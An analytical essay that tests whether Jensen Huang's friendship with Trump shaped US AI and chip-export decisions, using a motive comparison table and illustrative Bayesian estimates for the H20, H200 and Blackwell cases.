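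The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that governments look after business even when nobody lobbies them, because they need companies to invest and hire. By this reasoning, Nvidia would have power over Trump's AI policy even if its chief executive, Jensen Huang, never spoke to him. Hinton would then be right to worry about the industry but wrong to single out Huang's friendship with Trump.

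Trump had other advisers and donors who were pushing for similar policies and would have given him much the same advice if he had never met Huang. Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024, and Trump chose him as his AI adviser that December, weeks before first meeting Huang. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024. Their firm had already announced that it would fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many politicians took this as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI.

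The table compares which decisions each motive would lead one to expect. The last column gives what Huang probably wanted.

| Decision | Dislike of regulation | Rivalry with China | Markets and investment | Huang's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to slow American labs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allow H20 and H200 sales to China | Yes | No | Weakly | Yes |
| Restrict Claude Fable 5 | No | Unclear | No | No |
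| Refuse Blackwell sales to China | No | Yes | No | No |
| Restrict Chinese use of chips abroad | No | Yes | No | No |

No single explanation fits every row, but all of them predict the decision that worries Hinton, the refusal to slow American labs. That decision is therefore the least useful evidence for which explanation is right.

### Separating influence from agreement

A decision by Trump is evidence of Huang's influence only if it would have been less likely without that influence. When all of Trump's advisers wanted the same thing, it would probably have happened anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Trump had a 95 per cent chance of revoking Biden's AI order if Huang could sway him and a 90 per cent chance if not. Someone who had thought it 50 per cent likely that Huang could sway Trump would raise that only to 51 per cent on learning that Trump had revoked the order. Decisions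 on which Huang disagreed with other allies of Trump are much more useful evidence.

A change of policy soon after a meeting is also some evidence of influence, but the timing could be coincidence. By September 2026 Trump and Huang had appeared together in public six times in his second term, according to The News International, and they also met and spoke in private. If they met once a month, about 13 per cent of all decisions would fall within four days after a meeting by chance alone. Meetings also tend to happen when a decision is near. On 31 January 2025, the day he first met Huang, Trump signed the order to repeal ten rules for each new one, but he had already promised this during his campaign.

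### The H20 reversal

The July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales meets both parts of the test better than most decisions do, because national security specialists opposed it and it came four days after Huang met Trump.

There are good explanations other than access, and the H20 might have been the next concession to China whether or not Huang visited. At the beginning of July, a week before that meeting, the Commerce Department had already lifted restrictions on chip-design software sales to China as part of a trade truce. Trump had also removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, that spring and cut the National Security Council's staff, which left fewer officials to defend strict controls.

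However, Beijing soon discouraged its companies from buying the H20, which suggests that the chip wasn't what China most wanted from the truce. Nvidia badly wanted the sales, and the administration defended them with Huang's own argument. If the reversal had a 60 per cent chance with Huang's influence and a 30 per cent chance without it, the person who began 50 per cent confident in his influence should now be about 67 per cent confident. The H20 decision is therefore moderate evidence that Huang can change policy, at least when he asks for something specific and Sacks is on his side.

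### The Blackwell refusal

Huang was even keener to sell Blackwell chips to China, but Trump refused. This is the clearest known disagreement between Huang and Trump's senior officials. The chance of a refusal might have been 40 per cent if Huang could usually sway Trump, and 80 per cent if he couldn't. On those figures, the same person's confidence that Huang could usually sway Trump would fall from 67 per cent back to 50.

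The refusal is strong evidence that Trump doesn't simply do what Huang tells him. It is weaker evidence that Huang has no influence, because the officials reportedly had to talk Trump out of agreeing, so Huang may have partly persuaded him. A month later Trump allowed the weaker H200, which may have been a compromise between Huang and the officials.

The two cases are consistent if Huang can win when senior officials support him or are divided, but loses when they unite against him. The same pattern may apply to American labs. In June 2026, officials wanted restrictions on frontier models and imposed them despite Trump's friendship with Huang. In September, Huang was on the winning side, but the best-known supporters of a slowdown were outside the government, so he had not beaten a united group of Trump's officials.

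Better evidence may take years to appear. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request a president's records five years after he leaves office, which would be January 2034 for Trump. He can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years. Even then, the only record of a phone call in the middle of the night may be a log entry.
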